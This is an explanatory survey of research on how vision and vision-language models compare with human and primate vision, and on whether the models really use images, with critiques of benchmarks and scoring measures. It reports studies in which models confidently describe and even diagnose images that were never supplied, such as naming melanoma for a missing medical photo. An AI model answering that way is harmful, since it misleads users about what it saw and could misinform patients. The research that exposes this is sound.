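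*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) examined models' descriptions of pictures. All the models recognised objects well in MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. On a second collection, the older models misrecognised objects much more often, though these errors became less frequent over time. Newer models can still make odd mistakes. Gemini, for example, mistook a lamp for a second gun. These results suggest that accuracy has kept improving, but they don't show whether current models misrecognise the same objects as people do.

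### Predicting activity in the brain

Some neuroscientists regard networks as the best available models of how the brain recognises objects, largely because activity inside a network can predict the activity of brain cells. This is a stronger claim than saying that networks match people's scores.

Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques. This area is the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. The monkeys saw 1,960 computer-made images of animals, cars, fruit and other things, each on a randomly chosen background. For every recording site, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of a network's units to the cells' responses to 80% of the images, then used the same weights to predict the responses to the other 20%.

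Brain cells respond slightly differently each time the same image is shown, and no model can predict those differences. A network's score is therefore the share of the predictable variation that it predicts. If 60% of the variation in a cell's responses repeats from one showing to the next and a network predicts 30% of the total variation, its score is 50%.

The best networks predicted IT responses about as well as recordings from V4, an earlier stage of the same pathway, but none predicted all of the predictable variation. In a separate comparison, the researchers used the activity of the cells and the models to sort the images into categories. Zeiler and Fergus's network did as well as the sample of IT cells after the researchers added noise to the network and limited it to the same number of signals. A deliberately simple model of the brain's first visual area, like the one that did well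 on Caltech-101, scored close to chance. Cadieu and colleagues concluded only that performance no longer ruled out that networks work like the visual system.

Later researchers built a ranking called Brain-Score from predictions of brain activity and some measures of behaviour. CORnet-S, which had the highest score in 2019, was designed with the brain's feedback connections in mind. Despite its score, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that its errors on cue-conflict images were no more like people's than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. Its kappa with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50. The low ceiling affects both figures, but it doesn't explain why the two networks made such similar errors, with a kappa of 0.71 between them.

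Firestone makes the opposite objection, that such rankings may be too harsh. A small child would almost certainly score low on behaviour, despite having a human brain.

### The dispute over "deep problems"

Jeffrey Bowers and twelve colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that a network can predict brain activity well while having little in common with biological vision, because the test images were not chosen to show which features produce the predictions. They also argued that networks explain almost none of the findings of experimental psychology. They wanted researchers to change one factor at a time and test whether a model responds as people do, instead of competing for the best prediction score.

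A network unit can predict a brain cell's responses without responding to the same feature. Suppose the cell responds to round things and the unit to smooth surfaces. If all the round things in the test images are smooth fruit and everything else is rough, the unit will predict the cell perfectly, even on images held back from the fitting. Only a smooth banana or a rough ball would reveal the difference. Cadieu and colleagues held back 20% of their images, but this test has the same weakness as measuring accuracy on an ordinary held-out test set. Their random backgrounds removed one surface cue, but not those on the objects themselves.

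The journal published replies in 2023. DiCarlo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Brain-Score, objected that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model, and said they were adding new comparisons with people to the ranking. Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so one network's failure does not refute the rest. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) acknowledged the problems and proposed fixing them through training. In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks would play an important part in modelling human vision, but still thought that many claims of similarity were unjustified.

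Bowers and colleagues are right about the prediction scores, and the lack of a rival model does not make a confounded score more informative. Golan and colleagues' point limits how widely the other criticism applies, because several failures that once seemed general, including those on same-different judgements and on the arrangement of an object's parts, turned out to depend on the network and its training.

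### Does a network have to see as people do?

A model meant to explain human vision needs to share people's weaknesses. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, recommend comparing networks with people on reaction times and the course of learning, as well as accuracy. They don't think superhuman accuracy disqualifies a network, because psychologists already start with models of a perfect observer and add human limits, such as poor memory, until the model behaves as people do.

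Whether a network makes human-like errors doesn't settle whether it recognises objects. It could recognise them reliably by a different method from people's, or it could make the same errors as people because it uses the same shortcuts, such as judging an object by its usual surroundings.

Buckner argued in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that critics examine machines sceptically but score them against an inflated idea of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". The results above give this view some support. People missed about one in eight of Funke and colleagues' outlines. Different people's errors also agree only moderately, with average kappas between 0.32 and 0.48 on the images used in 2020, so there is no single human pattern for a network to match.

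Unusual errors are still a reason to investigate. They could come from a reliable method that people don't use, or from a shortcut that will fail at another hospital. Kappa can't distinguish the two, but researchers can by changing the suspected cue or testing the network at a new site.

In some uses, it helps if a network's errors differ from people's. Suppose a radiologist and a network each miss ten of 100 tumours, and doctors follow up whatever either of them finds. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss about one tumour. If they share five errors (a kappa of 0.44 over those tumours), five patients go undiagnosed. Of two networks with the same accuracy and equally many false alarms, the one with less human-like errors is therefore the better second reader.

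## Do models that combine vision and language use the picture?

A vision-language model can pick up surface cues from the question as well as from the image. In 2026 researchers reported that leading models could answer a third to a half of the questions on several well-known image tests without the images. This is a serious fault in the tests. But with the images, the models also answered many questions that they had got wrong from the text alone, so the result doesn't show that they ignore images. They are much less reliable at precise visual tasks, such as tracing a line or noticing that part of an object is missing.

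### Questions that give away the answer

Visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a photograph, became a standard test in the mid-2010s. Early models relied heavily on the wording of the question and often ignored the photograph (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025, *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*). If most photographs paired with "What sport is this?" show tennis, a model can usually answer correctly by saying "tennis" without using the photograph.

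Goyal and colleagues (2017) repaired the best-known collection by pairing its photographs. For each question, workers looked for a similar photograph for which the correct answer was different. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer for both, so it scores at most 50% on complete pairs, and zero if a pair counts only when both answers are right.

Pairing takes a lot of work, and many later tests did not use it. Pitta and colleagues also found that Llama 3.2 Vision, a model from 2024, tended to make up content when they withheld the visual information.

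### Descriptions of pictures that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for the same behaviour. They wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and sent them without the images. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if the model neither mentioned the missing image nor showed any doubt. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of them gave mirage answers more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro claimed to read a Texas number plate and to count 98 people in a crowd. Asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

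The rate depends on the prompt. An ordinary instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised it to between 90% and 100% for most models. The rate was lower in the companies' chat apps than through their APIs until the prompt said there was one attachment. It may be slightly too high, because a general textbook answer that described no particular image would have been counted.

In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when there was none, and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. The model named a disease more often than it answered "normal" and "no diagnosis" combined, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. So a patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

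Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found something similar in seven models that anyone can download. They added "unknown" to the possible answers, but six of the seven almost never chose it when there was no image. Qwen3-VL-32B did choose it for 81% of pictures that were mostly noise, so it could recognise when a picture was useless, even though it could not recognise when one was missing.

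These failures are dangerous, but they occur when models have no image, so they are little evidence of what the same models do when they have one.

### Dividing the blind score by the ordinary one

Asadi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 six standard tests, with and without the images. Three of the tests cover academic subjects and videos (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and three cover radiology, microscopy and general medicine (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The researchers divided each model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and from 60% to 99% on individual tests.

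This measure is misleading because it gives credit for guessing. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a model gets 25% right without the images and 60% with them. Its mirage score is 25 ÷ 60, or 0.42, although 25% is exactly what random guessing would get. A fairer version subtracts the chance score from both figures:

corrected score = (blind accuracy − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

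The example now gives 0 ÷ 35, or zero. If blind accuracy were 40%, the mirage score would be 0.67 and the corrected score 15 ÷ 35, or 0.43.

The correction assumes that a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × chance, so k = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). The corrected score is k without the images divided by k with them.

The difference matters most for yes-or-no questions, such as those that Asadi and colleagues used from VQA-RAD. A model that got 80% right with images would have a mirage score of 0.63 if it guessed at random without them. If "yes" is the right answer more often than "no", a model that always says "yes" does better than random guessing, and its accuracy should be the baseline instead of 50%.

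Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the tests. These counts are enough to calculate both measures. The corrected scores below assume four answer choices per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two tests.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
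| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
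| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The mirage scores in the table average 0.63 and the corrected ones 0.47. Even the uncorrected average is below the reported 70–80%, though that figure also covers Claude Opus 4.5 and three more tests, including VQA-RAD, where guessing scores high. The paper also claims that every model got more right without images than the images then added, but in the table Gemini 3 Pro got 32% of MicroVQA right without images and gained 37 points with them. These counts may come from a separate run, but 70–80% still looks too high as a general summary.

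A corrected score of 0.47 still counts against the tests. MMMU-Pro had already removed questions that text-only models could answer, and the models still got nearly half of the rest right without images.

Some tests look poor even after correcting for chance. In *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, averaged 58.8% with the images and 53.8% without them, when chance was about 37%. The corrected score is 0.77, meaning that the models kept about 77% of their above-chance accuracy without the images, so the images added little.

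### What a high blind score leaves open

Suppose a test asks what colour the banana in a photograph is. Someone with their eyes shut will say "yellow" and usually be right, because most bananas in photographs are yellow. The test can distinguish this person from someone who looks only if the photograph shows a banana of another colour, such as green.

For the same reason, a high blind score does not prove that a model ignores the images it is given. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without the images and 90 with them, the images must have changed its answers to at least 20 questions. The model may also have used the images on the other 80. The 70 questions it got right without the images are poor evidence of vision, because a model could have answered them without looking.

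Asadi and colleagues accept this. They claim only that current tests often cannot distinguish between visual understanding and good inference from text, not that models never use images.

ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion weights, on 100,000 of these questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

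Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions. The result is strong evidence of dataset bias, since something in the wording of the questions and options must predict the answers. It is poor evidence about radiologists, because they were reading X-rays, while the model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and had learned their regularities. Those regularities would not help it diagnose a patient from an X-ray alone.

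### Told to guess

Researchers often measure a blind baseline by telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on all three tests they tried than when they left out the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, its score was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

They suggest that a model works in two ways. When told the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. Otherwise it imagines an image and draws on patterns in the test that it does not use when guessing. This is possible, but even a trivial change to a prompt can affect a score. When Pitta and colleagues changed only the order in which a prompt listed three possible answers, Llama 3.2 Vision changed its answer for about half of the items.

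Whatever the explanation, a baseline measured by asking for a guess can be too low, so researchers should also try the ordinary prompt without the image. They should leave out the name of the test, because including it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without the images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. This suggests the model had learned something about those tests in training.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

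Asadi and colleagues propose a fix called B-Clean. They first test each model in a comparison without images. They then remove every question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. When they compared GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three tests.

Much of that could be luck. If three models guess independently on a four-choice question, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. With five choices it is 49%. Real models tend to make similar guesses, which lowers these figures, but B-Clean still removes many questions that nobody could answer from the text. Comparing more models would remove even more.

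A model that ignored the images and repeated the answers it gave without them would get all the remaining questions wrong. The table gives the accuracy on these questions with images.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |

On MMMU-Pro, all three models scored far above the 25% expected from fresh guesses, so they must have used the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well on these questions as on the whole test. These results are some of the best evidence that the models use images, although the study that reports them is best known for suggesting that they don't.

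The MicroVQA scores are close to chance. The models may have been unable to read the microscope images, or the wording may have led them to a wrong answer. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. B-Clean is more likely to keep questions with wrong official answers than other questions, because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong.

Asadi and colleagues also report that the models' ranking changed on two of the three tests, but both changes are too small to mean much. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models that swapped places had been 0.4 points apart. On MMMU-Pro they ended up 1.1 points apart, which is about five questions.

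Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, filtered 18 tests more carefully. Five smaller models (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) answered each question eight times from the text alone. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Yuan and colleagues removed a question only if the average score over all 40 attempts was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions, so a single lucky guess could not remove it. They removed 41% of the 23,250 questions, which is probably a better estimate of how many do not need the image.

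They then removed questions that nearly every model got right with the image, as well as 1,569 that people confirmed were faulty. On the remaining 7,262 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66.8% across seven kinds of task, GPT-5 51.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 47.2%. The average over all 27 models they tested was 20 points lower than on the original questions. Reliance on text doesn't explain the whole drop, since removing the easiest questions lowers any average.

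The 27 models ranked almost the same on the filtered questions as on the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Text cues had therefore inflated the scores but had little effect on the ranking.

### Changing the picture

Researchers can test whether a model relies on the picture by changing the picture so that it and the text cues point to different answers. Lan and colleagues began with a weaker change. They deleted a random 75% of the image tokens, the numerical pieces into which a vision-language model converts a picture. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a photograph, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%.

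Without any image, all seven models fell to near chance on POPE, so they did rely on the photographs. Lan and colleagues point out that each token may already contain information from other parts of the picture. A person can also often recognise a dog from a quarter of a photograph. The result shows that POPE does not require fine detail.

Hiding or replacing the object revealed more. When asked whether an object was in a photograph that contained it, Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes 96% of the time. It still answered yes 90% of the time when a black mask covered exactly the object, but the mask's silhouette could have identified the object. A black rectangle, which also hides the outline, lowered the figure to 74%. A person asked whether a baseball glove is in a picture of a baseball player might also guess that it is behind the rectangle.

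Lan and colleagues then had an image generator replace the object with something unrelated, so that the right answer became "no". Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 35% of the time, Gemma 3 12B 50% and LLaVA-1.5-7B 63%. Some photographs may have contained a second example of the object, but that is unlikely to account for so many errors. The background evidently served as a surface cue again, so a model can use a picture without basing its answer on whether the object is there.

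The models in that study are open and fairly small. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) gave leading models pictures of objects with an essential part edited out and asked whether that part was visible.

| Model | Right answers on edited pictures |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% |

On the unedited pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 94.9% of the time. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 118 trials, so the difference between the two Gemini models could be chance. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be chance. The errors resemble those Vo and colleagues found in 2025, when models reported an animal's usual number of legs even after someone had added one.

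In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) made a test called ContraSense from generated pictures of improbable things, such as a burning ice cube or a cat larger than a house. They generated ordinary pictures in the same way for comparison. GPT-4.1 scored 60% on the improbable pictures and 86% on the ordinary ones. People scored 96% on the improbable ones.

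Lin and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but their measure is much stricter than the share of questions answered correctly. Each picture comes with six questions, and the model scores zero on the picture if it gets any of them wrong. If mistakes on the six questions were independent, a model that got 92% of questions right would score 0.92⁶, or 61%. GPT-4.1 may therefore have answered more than nine in ten questions correctly. It also wrote the questions, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

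The drop from 86% to 60% is still substantial, though one of the six questions differed between the two kinds of picture. The clearest result came from replacing every picture with noise. The eight models still averaged more than 95% on a common-sense question about each ordinary picture. They did much worse on the corresponding question about the improbable pictures, so answering that question did require the picture. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

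Newer models can also resist misleading text. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), models described scientific figures, and GPT-4o graded the descriptions. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.2. With altered captions, both scored 91.3, so the false text made almost no difference. GPT-5.2's score fell to 88.9 when blurring hid information that the model could recover from the context, and to 81.7 when the information could not be recovered. A model that relied mainly on the text should have lost more from the altered captions than from the blurring.

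### Looking for ungrounded answers inside the model

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether a model's activations reveal when an answer is not based on the picture, which would make it unnecessary to edit pictures to find out. They asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, each question with and without the image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said, without the image, that it needed it. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's activations when it had the image.

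To keep the probes from relying on the topic, Ben-Levi and colleagues paired responses about the same image that answered slightly reworded versions of the same question. On these pairs, simple probes on the model's main stream of activations were right 57–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses usually did worse.

The best probes used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 97% on one test. That figure is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing the responses with and without the image. When the two responses are nearly the same, the activations probably differ less too, and a probe could use that to predict the label.

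The labels have a deeper problem, the same one as with the yellow banana. They would count a model as mirage-like if it gave the obvious answer without the picture, even if it used the picture when it had one. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are a rule of thumb and that their evidence is only correlational. They also hypothesise two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text and one in which it forms a false internal image. Testing this would require altering the model's activations to see whether its answers change.

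### Circles, lines and other tasks that need the picture

A test can also avoid text cues by asking about arbitrary shapes. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues used seven simple tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap, which letter of a word is circled, or how many coloured paths connect two stations on a map. Guessing would get 24% right on average, and they expected people to get 100%.

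| Model | Average over the seven tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 45.7% |

"Blind" is an exaggeration, since every model did much better than chance. Most models also did better when the shapes were further apart, and some then made almost no mistakes. To locate the problem, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of the vision part of two small open models. For two of the tasks, the classifiers were right at least 99.47% of the time. The language part had therefore received the information but failed to turn it into the right answer.

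Newer models do better on the same test. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL-32B scored 87.0%. GPT-5 mini scored 62.0% with minimal reasoning and 75.8% with extensive reasoning, whereas in 2024 models that reasoned for longer did no better than the others. The Qwen figures come from the model's own developer. The test had also been public for more than a year, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar pictures.

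BabyVision, a newer test with 388 questions, covers basic visual skills such as telling similar shapes apart and following a line. Adults got 94.1% right, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Scores varied widely between tasks. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.3% on tracing lines through intersections, where most other models scored zero, but no model got more than 20.5% on counting blocks in three dimensions.

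Even a task that seems to need the picture needs a baseline from a model that answers without it. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) tests models on visual illusions and anomalies. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 39.6% without seeing the pictures. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 69.2% with them, but the chat version of GPT-5 averaged only 35.2%, less than GPT-4 Turbo did without them. GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged from 3% to 88% between categories, so a model's average over categories is weak evidence of how much it saw.

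The most recent results again show rapid but uneven progress. On *SenseBench* (2026), which tests basic perception of satellite and aerial images, people scored 89.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.8% and GPT-5.4 62.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 87.2% on "whether" questions but only 59.9% on "how" questions, while people got about 90% on both. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) collects tasks that vision-language models tend to get wrong. On the group of tasks where GPT-5 did worst, it scored 42%, compared with 56% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
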